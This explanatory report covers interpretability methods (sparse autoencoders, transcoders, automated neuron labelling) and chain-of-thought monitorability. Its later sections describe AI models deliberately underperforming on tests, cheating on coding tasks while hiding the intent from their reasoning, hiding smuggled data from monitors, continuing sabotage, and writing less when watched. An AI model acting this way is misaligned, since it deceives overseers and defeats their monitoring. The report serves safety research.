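Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates part of the model's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. Its features replace the model's multilayer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

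The best replacement for a small 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, so matching it was harder than it would be on ordinary text.

For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add the missing part back as an error term, so that the output matches the original exactly. They also freeze the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, in the pattern it had on that prompt. One feature's effect on another is then the first feature's strength multiplied by a fixed weight. For example, a feature with strength 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the next feature's input, and another with strength 3 and a weight of −0.2 subtracts 0.6. The total input is 0.4, and the next feature becomes active if this exceeds its threshold.

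The graph can have millions of these connections even for a short prompt. A pruning program removes those with little influence on the answer, typically cutting the number of points in the graph to a tenth while losing 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of connections often remain. A researcher then works out what the features mean, groups similar ones and traces the main paths. Finally, the researcher tests the graph on the original model, as in the Dallas example.

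In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for saying each word's first letter, to a feature for saying "DAG". "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mattered by directing the model's attention, which the method holds fixed and can't explain. The graph also shows how the error terms affect later features, but not what caused them.

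The work is also slow. Anthropic said in 2025 that understanding the circuits for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort. Lindsey and colleagues succeeded about a quarter of the time, so if each attempt took three hours, researchers would spend about 12 hours for every prompt they understood, though they might save some time by giving up early on hopeless ones. A frontier model can write thousands of words on a single task and serve millions of users, so people can trace only a tiny sample of what it does. AI systems that label features could reduce the time, but they would not fill the gaps in the graph.

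### SAEs against simple probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, the method should already do something useful that simpler methods could not. They tested this on the task of detecting whether a user intends harm.

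The team collected harmful and harmless requests and disguised some of the harmful ones with jailbreaks. They also made some harmful-looking requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained classifiers on the activations that 4,046 prompts produced in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and other changes that had not appeared in training.

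Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that used only a few meaningful features seemed less likely to rely on coincidences in the training data. But the SAE classifiers did worse than an ordinary linear probe, which achieved an almost perfect AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. A classifier using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did nearly perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

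Another test suggested that one reason was that the SAE had lost information the probe used. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones. Another possible reason is that harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might do poorly with so few features.

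The SAEs did help in one way. One of the features that best separated the two groups of training prompts responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless group contained questions. The team corrected this before the main comparison, so the probe benefited from what the SAE had found. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could identify such problems about as well. They say in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong method for comparison.

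Other comparisons are less one-sided. Smith and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which SAEs were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology. Researchers also disagree about steering. *AxBench* reports that even simple methods steer models better than SAEs, while a reply argues that SAEs can outperform them. A Stanford web page, *Methodological disaster zone*, presents both. Smith and colleagues expected that SAEs would not transform the field and made research on them a lower priority, though they did not call them useless.

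Results from 2026 give some support to both sides. The 9% figure from Korznikov and colleagues makes the failures less surprising, since a classifier can't use a feature that the dictionary lacks. But in its work on Alzheimer's disease, Goodfire used SAE features to discover that a model relied on the length of DNA fragments. A probe could have confirmed this only if someone had already thought to test for fragment length. Smith and colleagues had thought SAEs were most promising for this sort of exploration.

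### Whether cost, coverage or usefulness is the main limit

Universities can rarely afford to train a set of SAEs like Gemma Scope, and nobody could afford to train SAEs with a billion features at every layer of a frontier model. But large developers can afford much more than they have published. Anthropic spends billions of dollars on computing for training and research, and an SAE of the size DeepMind used most often for its 9-billion-parameter model takes about a day to train on eight chips.

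Coverage matters most when a developer wants to rule something out, such as a hidden goal. If no feature for that goal is active, the model may not have the goal, or the dictionary may lack the feature. Amodei's "MRI for AI" would have to tell these two cases apart, and current SAEs can't. Finding a worrying feature isn't conclusive either. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned that knowing about lies is different from lying.

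For now, the main limit on SAEs is probably their usefulness. When a developer knows what to look for and has examples of it, a probe costs almost nothing and often works better. SAEs have a clearer advantage when nobody knows what to look for, but the evidence for this so far comes from a few cases. An expensive, incomplete dictionary would be worth paying for if it regularly exposed faults that cheaper methods missed. Until SAEs do that, larger ones will be hard to justify, even for a company that can easily afford them.

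## Using AI for interpretability, and whether large models are easier to read

Interpretability takes a lot of human time. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind one short prompt. Capable AI agents could take over much of this work, and a company could run thousands of them at once. Each advance in capability would then also speed up interpretability. Some researchers also say that large modern models are easier to read than small, older ones.

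### How a model labels a neuron

In 2023, a team at OpenAI that included Nick Cammarata used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older language model. The method is a loop:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation on each token, and proposes an explanation such as "words about dogs".
2. GPT-4 then sees only the explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
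3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations. The score is close to 1 if they rise and fall together and close to 0 if they are unrelated.
4. GPT-4 can revise a poor explanation, using examples that contradict it, and repeat the test.

An explanation can score well and still be incomplete. Suppose the real activations on four words are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the predictions are 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, although the explanation missed the activation on the fourth word.

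A simpler test is to predict only whether the neuron is active. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies it to a language model that keeps only its most active neurons switched on. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described 100 randomly chosen neurons, then used each description to sort 20 new passages, half of which activated the neuron. It got 86.6% right, where guessing would get 50%. That was 43% better than for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well, which implies about 61% for the ordinary model. The researchers chose strongly activating passages more often than weakly activating ones, so the test also reveals little about weak activations.

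### Agents that run their own experiments

Besides labeling the text it receives, a research agent can choose new examples, switch neurons off, and drop an explanation that fails. In *NeuronScope* (2026), several agents work together to explain one neuron. They break down what activates it into simple conditions that a test could disprove, then group similar conditions. One neuron might end up with two explanations, one about causes and one about prepositions.

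Goodfire has published more detailed success rates. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had agents investigate neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and write short descriptions of them. They then tested what another model could do with the descriptions:

- **Predict whether a neuron fires in a passage.** The model was right 95% of the time when it had to tell such passages from random text.
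- **Simulate the neuron.** Switching a neuron off makes Qwen's predictions worse. Putting in simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage that the researchers counted as repairable.
- **Write text that activates the neuron.** The new text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The writing test is the most convincing, because a vague description would give the model little idea of what to write. The 95% figure is less impressive for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires in 1,000 passages out of a million, and the model correctly classifies 95% of the passages where the neuron fires and 95% of those where it doesn't. The model would find 950 of the 1,000 but also flag about 50,000 passages where the neuron is silent, so 98% of its flags would be wrong. The simulation result also covers only strong activations.

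In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, tested whether neurons chosen in this way are useful, using a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to pick them in open-weight models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Their main advantage is that they need no labelled examples or extra training.

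### Why a good score can mislead

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many seemingly clear features from a one-layer language model, including one that appeared to represent God. But *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains that researchers who looked more closely at such features found them much vaguer. A "God" feature might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

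An explanation can correctly describe what activates a neuron and still leave out what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John" (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). It does so for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John.

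Plausible feature labels don't prove that a model has learned anything. Sparse autoencoders can find features that look interpretable even in a network with random weights, perhaps because the text itself contains patterns that the network passes on. Researchers therefore need to compare the features' scores with those from an untrained network.

These errors could occur even if the model writing the explanations had no reason to mislead. A model with a dangerous tendency might try to hide the same tendency in another model. A false description would usually fail the scoring test, because it would predict the wrong activations. But the "John" example suggests that a model could pass the test by describing the neuron's activations accurately and omitting its effect. Natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, raise the same concern. A developer could use an older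 model that it trusts more, but that model might write worse explanations.

### Cammarata's essay

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, now at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that researchers gave up on studying individual neurons too early. They had found neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. They attributed this to superposition, which would make studying neurons one at a time nearly hopeless. Cammarata says he and much of the field misread the evidence. He now thinks most such neurons learned one pattern and then extended it to related ones, a process he calls recursive generalization.

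His main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 Google image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata helped write the 2020 paper that made the neuron famous as a mixture of unrelated concepts, but he now says that both images contain a V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

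In language models the connection can be harder to see. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* gives the researcher's example of a neuron that responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably call the neuron a mixture.

But an imaginative person can find something in common among almost any set of examples. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a newsletter essay sympathetic to Cammarata, invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and proposes that all of them are made in Italy. An explanation is useful only if it also predicts which new examples will activate the neuron and which won't. The V-shape explanation does fairly well on this test. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron it describes responds to fox faces but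 not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

Cammarata also gives evidence that a network's architecture affects how easy it is to interpret. When researchers first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, they found almost none of its neurons easy to interpret. He says that after improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

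His figures for language models are as follows:

| Model | What he or his team examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | Neurons, using the tools of the time | 1.7% interpreted |
| GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | 500 randomly chosen neurons | About 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 | Neuron poles, in a preliminary audit | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained |
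| Kimi K3, in 2026 | Not yet described in detail | "Similar" results |

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model with trillions of parameters, so a solid result for it would show that the approach works at a much larger scale. According to the essay, a companion paper would cover it in more detail. That paper, by Tigges and colleagues, appeared on 10 November, but its main results are for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the claim about Kimi K3 remains preliminary.

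### What the percentages leave out

These figures measure different things, so they don't show a rise from 1.7% to 90% in three years. The 1.7% counts neurons whose explanations passed a fixed automated score. The 70% counts neurons that seem to have one main meaning, judged by a looser standard and with much better tools. Both figures are for GPT-2 XL, so the model itself can't have become any clearer. The definition of "one main meaning" matters far more than the sample size, since the margin of error for 70% of 500 neurons is only about 4 percentage points.

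The Qwen3-32B figure counts "poles" rather than neurons. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each sign as a separate pole that may have its own job. If 90% of poles had one main job, and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job for each pole (0.9 × 0.9). Even in those neurons, the two jobs could be unrelated.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that people could understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of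 a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks, and knowing the main meaning of both neurons wouldn't reveal the plan.

A model may be hard to understand even if most of its neurons are readable. Suppose a behaviour depends on 20 neurons and researchers understand 90% of all neurons. If the neurons they don't understand are distributed at random, the chance that they understand all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. They might roughly understand the behaviour without all 20, but the missing neurons could be the most important ones for safety.

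*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes two further criticisms. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation. His figure could be compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because someone could know what most neurons mainly do without knowing how they work together to produce an answer.

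Other reactions were warmer. One OpenAI employee wrote that people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history". Interpretability specialists seem to have been less enthusiastic. Leo Gao, lead author of OpenAI's paper on sparse autoencoders for GPT-4, was reportedly among those who thought it was merely fine.

The essay also doesn't refute superposition in general. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several concepts, without superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and stores only two concepts, as the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere, but each neuron helps represent both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise warns that polysemantic neurons alone don't prove superposition. Researchers may therefore have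 been too quick to explain some neurons by superposition, but it could still occur elsewhere in the same network.

### Tests before and after the essay

Arora, Wu and colleagues returned to neurons before Cammarata did. In January 2026, their paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. If researchers can trace circuits through the neurons themselves, they don't have to train a dictionary or accept the errors from its imperfect reconstructions.

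The companion paper tests part of Cammarata's case. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one role or one role that mattered far more than the rest, though Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check on his essay.

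Shone and Dunlap provide more independent support. They looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that recalling one fact usually involves many neurons, but most of them represent something related to it. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) similarly identifies groups of neurons that support steps in arithmetic and in reasoning that combines several facts.

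None of these results replicates Cammarata's counts of neurons with one main meaning. An independent team could do so by giving several people the same random sample of neurons, without telling them which model each neuron came from, and checking how often they agree.

### Whether larger models are easier to read

Cammarata expects larger models to learn neurons that respond to a narrower range of inputs, which makes them easier to recognise. Earlier evidence is mixed. In 2023, researchers probed models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that the larger ones represented a concept with fewer neurons on average, though some concepts followed other patterns. But OpenAI's automated explanations from the same year worked less well on larger models, possibly because later layers were harder to explain. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models needed larger dictionaries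 to reach the same reconstruction error.

The best recent comparison, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model must keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, the figure from the companion paper. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

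Both trends are relevant, but the number of neurons matters more to someone tracing a particular answer. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest but needs only twenty times as many neurons per token, which is still twenty times as many for a researcher to examine. If each neuron also has a narrower role, an agent might explain it faster, but this study measured only how many neurons matter, not how clear they are.

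The difference between GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B doesn't settle whether size makes models easier to read, since the two also differ in architecture and training data. Cammarata's InceptionV1 result suggests that architecture alone can make a large difference, so developers might be able to make models easier to read without making them bigger.

### When automation would narrow the gap

Labelling every neuron may soon be affordable. If an agent could explain a neuron for $1, a model with 10 million neurons would cost $10 million, about as much as Anthropic spent every seven hours on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Explaining how the neurons interact would be much harder, because 10 million neurons form about 50 trillion pairs. Cammarata thinks each explanation makes the next one easier, as in a crossword, though he calls it "highly speculative" that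 this could be most of what interpretability needs. But in October 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, didn't expect people ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, for what he called fundamental reasons, according to Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad*.

Speeding up interpretability isn't enough if agents speed up capability research too. Suppose researchers take 12 months to understand a model and a new one appears every 6 months, so understanding one takes two release cycles. Agents then make interpretability research three times as fast, cutting the work to 4 months, but they also halve the time between releases to 3 months. If the new models take 50% more work to understand, researchers need 6 months, which is still two release cycles.

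Agents are already speeding up capability research. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #193* quotes a revised version of Anthropic's S-1, in which Anthropic warns that it may "imminently" meet its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". *AI #194* reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If other models have the same weakness, automation could widen the gap between capability and interpretability research. Capability researchers can often check an agent's idea against a benchmark, while interpretability researchers still lack an agreed measure of success.

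Automation would narrow the gap only if agents sped up interpretability more than they sped up capability research and the growth in what there is to explain. Companies would also have to give interpretability researchers enough agents and chips, and competition discourages this.

People would then need a way to check the results. If agents wrote a million explanations and researchers checked 1,000 at random, the researchers could estimate the overall error rate well. But if a single wrong explanation concealed a dangerous fault, they would have a 0.1% chance of having checked it. A better test would be to plant faults in a model and see whether the agents' explanations helped an auditor find them.

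## When better performance makes a model harder to read

Developers would have less interpretability work to do if models were easier to read. A model's chain of thought already lets a person follow much of its reasoning without examining the network's internals. Researchers have also built small networks with so few connections that people can trace them by hand. But readability can limit performance, and a developer may give it up for a model that is faster, cheaper or more capable.

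### Why hard problems push reasoning into text

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each token passes through them once. A later token can use the activations of earlier tokens, but only those from lower layers. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the model has layers therefore can't happen entirely inside the network. The model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in at the bottom layer, much as a person uses paper to multiply large numbers.

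*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes the chain of thought as a necessary part of the computation once a task is hard enough. This helps developers because a monitor, usually another AI model, can check the reasoning for signs of cheating or sabotage. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect or predict a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. The paper proposes two related measures: legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. A chain of thought consisting only of "The answer is clearly C" is perfectly legible but has almost no coverage.

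A model's written reasoning can be revealing. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a model that listed all ten correct answers to a test in its reasoning, then submitted only five of them and deliberately got others wrong. Someone who saw only the submission might have concluded that the model didn't know the answers.

But the argument from layers applies only to hard tasks. Deleting a log file takes few steps, so a model could decide to do it without writing anything down. A model can also write reasoning that leaves out what influenced it. In one of OpenAI's tests on health questions, a change to the prompt shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent justification. In Claude Opus 4.6's activations, Anthropic has found suspicions of being tested that the model's written reasoning didn't mention.

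### How training could make the text less useful

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several other organisations jointly warned that readable reasoning, a new opportunity for AI safety, is fragile (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). They asked developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is and to consider how training decisions would affect it.

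Longer reinforcement learning could unintentionally make a model's written reasoning harder to read. If training rewards only the final answer, the reasoning doesn't have to stay in clear English, and the model may drift into abbreviations or give ordinary words private meanings. The Decoder reports that words such as "marinade", "illusions" and "watchers" appeared far too often in the reasoning of some OpenAI models, with meanings that were hard to interpret.

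Rewarding or penalising the reasoning text directly is more dangerous, for the same reason that training against a deception probe is. In an OpenAI experiment from 2025, Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever its reasoning showed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to keep the intention out of its reasoning and went on cheating. Developers can also alter the reasoning by accident, since the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. Training a model to sound agreeable in its answers might make its reasoning sound agreeable too.

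A developer could also stop using text for reasoning altogether. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its activations from one step directly into the next, instead of choosing a token and reading it back. This lets each step pass on far more information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, while a list of 8,192 activations stored at 16 bits each holds up to 131,072 bits, nearly 8,000 times as much. Much of that capacity would probably go unused, but a model that could use even a little of it might reason better in fewer steps. A monitor would have no written reasoning to read, so developers would have to depend on white-box methods.

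### OpenAI's tests and the monitorability tax

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) presents a set of tests for monitorability. In each test, a model does a task and a monitor answers a question about what the model did. In some tests, the researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took to solve a problem, or judge whether its work has a particular property, such as a hidden cheat in a program.

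The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything clears no innocent cases, so it scores zero, and one that guesses by tossing a coin scores 0.25.

Guan and colleagues found that most frontier models of the time were fairly monitorable. Models with longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale OpenAI was then using did not noticeably reduce monitorability. They also found that a developer could often get more readable reasoning by replacing a large model that uses a short chain of thought with a smaller one that uses a longer chain and performs equally well. The monitorability tax is the extra computing power this usually takes in total, because the smaller model has to write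 more.

A hypothetical example shows how the tax arises. Producing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a model with 200 billion parameters uses 400 trillion operations to write 1,000 tokens. Suppose a model with 50 billion parameters needs 8,000 tokens to do equally well. It uses 800 trillion operations, twice as many for the same answer. If the small model writes each token four times as fast, the customer also waits twice as long.

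Other ways of learning more from a model take less compute. Guan and colleagues improved monitorability by asking the model follow-up questions after it had finished and showing the monitor the reasoning behind its replies. A developer could do this only for suspicious or important tasks.

### GPT-6 Astra writes less and controls it better

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI tested it with a monitor that read only the model's chain of thought. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the monitor did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, for most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes wrote nothing. When it wrote more, the gap narrowed, and in several tests it largely closed.

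Some of the loss remained even when the two models wrote equally long passages. On programming tasks that it could complete only by cheating, Sol tended to write explicitly that it was getting around a restriction, while Astra often described the same trick as ordinary reorganisation of the code. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment, but Astra's wording still makes the cheating harder for the monitor to detect.

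Other tests examined what Astra could hide if it tried. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also estimated how hard a maths problem each model could solve without writing anything. The table gives some of the results.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Human time for maths problems that the model solves half the time with no written reasoning (UK institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
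| Reasoning that obeys instructions on how to write it, for passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Reasoning that obeys such instructions (UK institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor detects from the reasoning when the model is told to hide them (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

The figures for obeying instructions measure controllability, a model's ability to shape its own chain of thought on request. OpenAI asked models to reason in alternating capital and small letters, or to think about something other than the question. When Astra was told to do the latter on a history question, it described dust floating in a sunlit room in its chain of thought and then answered correctly. This worries OpenAI because a model that can control its chain of thought on request might also do so to evade a monitor.

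The last row comes from multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. When OpenAI told the models to do badly, a practice known as sandbagging, both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to hide this, the monitor still caught Sol nearly every time but usually missed Astra. Choosing a wrong answer takes almost no reasoning, so one would expect a chain of thought to be least reliable on this kind of task. The task matters because developers use such tests to decide how dangerous a model is.

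Astra did much worse at hiding long calculations. OpenAI gave it programming work and secretly asked it to solve a maths problem on the side that would normally take 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. A monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected the maths every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra can't conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary text, a technique called steganography. *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a forum post, calls this claim unjustified. The experiment shows that Astra failed at this task when asked to succeed, but another task or a better prompt might have produced a different result.

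These results fit the argument from layers well. Astra still has to write out its reasoning on hard problems, and a monitor can then usually catch the model. But fewer problems are now hard enough to require this. Without written reasoning, Astra can solve maths problems that take people more than eight times as long as those Sol can solve, although the institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

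### Whether Astra hides things without being told to

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to misbehave or to evade a monitor. In one experiment with a weaker prompt, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server and, in some runs, added only that a monitor was reading its reasoning. The monitor caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention it. When the prompt mentioned it, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer successful attacks, even though OpenAI hadn't asked Astra to hide anything. Some successful attacks contained no written reasoning. A second monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught all of them.

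Actions are often enough to expose an obvious attack, and on average Astra's actions revealed more than Sol's. But in one test, where both models smuggled confidential figures out in a conference summary, Astra scored as easier to monitor because it was worse at hiding them. Sol hid the figures in acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put conspicuous blocks of encoded text in the page's comments. Actions are least informative when a model does poor work on purpose, since a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an accidental one.

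OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it judged the model better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But OpenAI says it identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning leaves out more of the evidence than Sol's does, some of the improvement may not be real. For the true rates to be equal, the monitor would have to miss about 53% of Astra's serious cases and none of Sol's. That seems like a lot for a monitor whose performance fell mainly on short reasoning, but the simulation can't rule it out.

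OpenAI has better evidence from tests of the models' actions. On very difficult hacking problems, Sol made a substantial attack on a decoy outside its assignment in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. That difference is hard to dismiss, although Astra may have behaved well partly because it suspected a test. In the coding simulation, it mentioned such suspicions in its reasoning more often than Sol did.

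### What made Astra harder to monitor

OpenAI says it is still investigating why Astra controls its written reasoning so well. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on that reasoning in training, and quite confident that no change in the network's design was responsible. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models. Its ability to work without written reasoning grew at the same time.

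If that correlation is causal, the problem will be hard to avoid. A model that can do more in a single pass through its layers is a better model, and shorter reasoning is cheaper to produce and quicker to read. A developer who rewards correct answers and penalises unnecessary length would be training the model to be harder to monitor while trying only to improve the product. OpenAI hasn't said that this happened with Astra.

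The company promises not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model is well aligned, but it does not state the limit. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving readable reasoning a core goal of the company's research and says the results show the importance of auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. The company is studying whether monitors could read activations instead. A decline in monitorability therefore gives a company a reason to spend more on interpretability, even if the company caused the decline by raising capability.

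### Similar signs in Anthropic's models

Anthropic reports a change in the same direction. According to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, Anthropic writes in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, that the model is better at acting covertly than earlier Claude models in several tests, especially when its reasoning is hidden from oversight. Anthropic adds that the model still scores low in absolute terms on its new tests of covert action, so the company still expects to detect harmful actions in high-stakes situations. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, broadly accepts this for now, but worries that Anthropic reviews each model as a small change from the last and may keep repeating an argument after it stops being credible.

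Of the recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also most often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Those suspicions appeared in writing, but a later model might have the same ones and not write them down. Its written reasoning would then look more reassuring than that of Mythos 5.2.

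Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the series, already showed a gap between its reasoning and its actions. In one test, Anthropic had it continue work in which an AI had begun to compromise a research project. A late version carried on with the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. When it did, it was also much more likely than the earlier models to act in ways that didn't match its written reasoning.

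Anthropic's and OpenAI's results come from different tests, so they can't show which company's model is easier to monitor. But together they make it less likely that Astra's decline was specific to one company's training.

### Building a network that people can read

A chain of thought is readable only as long as the model has to use it. Some researchers have instead tried to make the network itself readable. In November 2025, Leo Gao and other researchers at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code and forced nearly all of the weights to be zero. A zero weight removes a connection between two parts of the network, so each neuron can directly affect only a few others.

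Training is standard, except that after each update the program keeps only the largest weights and sets the rest to zero. It keeps fewer weights as training goes on, so the network starts out dense and gradually loses connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A grid connecting 1,000 neurons to another 1,000 has a million weights, so keeping one in a thousand would leave an average of one incoming connection per neuron. The method also limits how many activations can be nonzero at once.

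The researchers found the circuit for a task by removing as many parts of the network as they could while it still did the task well. They replaced each removed part with its average activation, so that it carried no information about the specific input. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One circuit closes quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. Later in the network, an attention operation finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. A person can follow every step. Another circuit tracks how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers realised that a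 long list would dilute the average, and used this to write inputs on which the model failed. Predicting a new failure is much stronger evidence of understanding than plausibly explaining behaviour already seen.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. One reason is that chips are designed to multiply full grids of numbers and aren't much faster when most of the numbers are zero. If an ordinary model cost $100 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Even $10 billion is more than Anthropic spent on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

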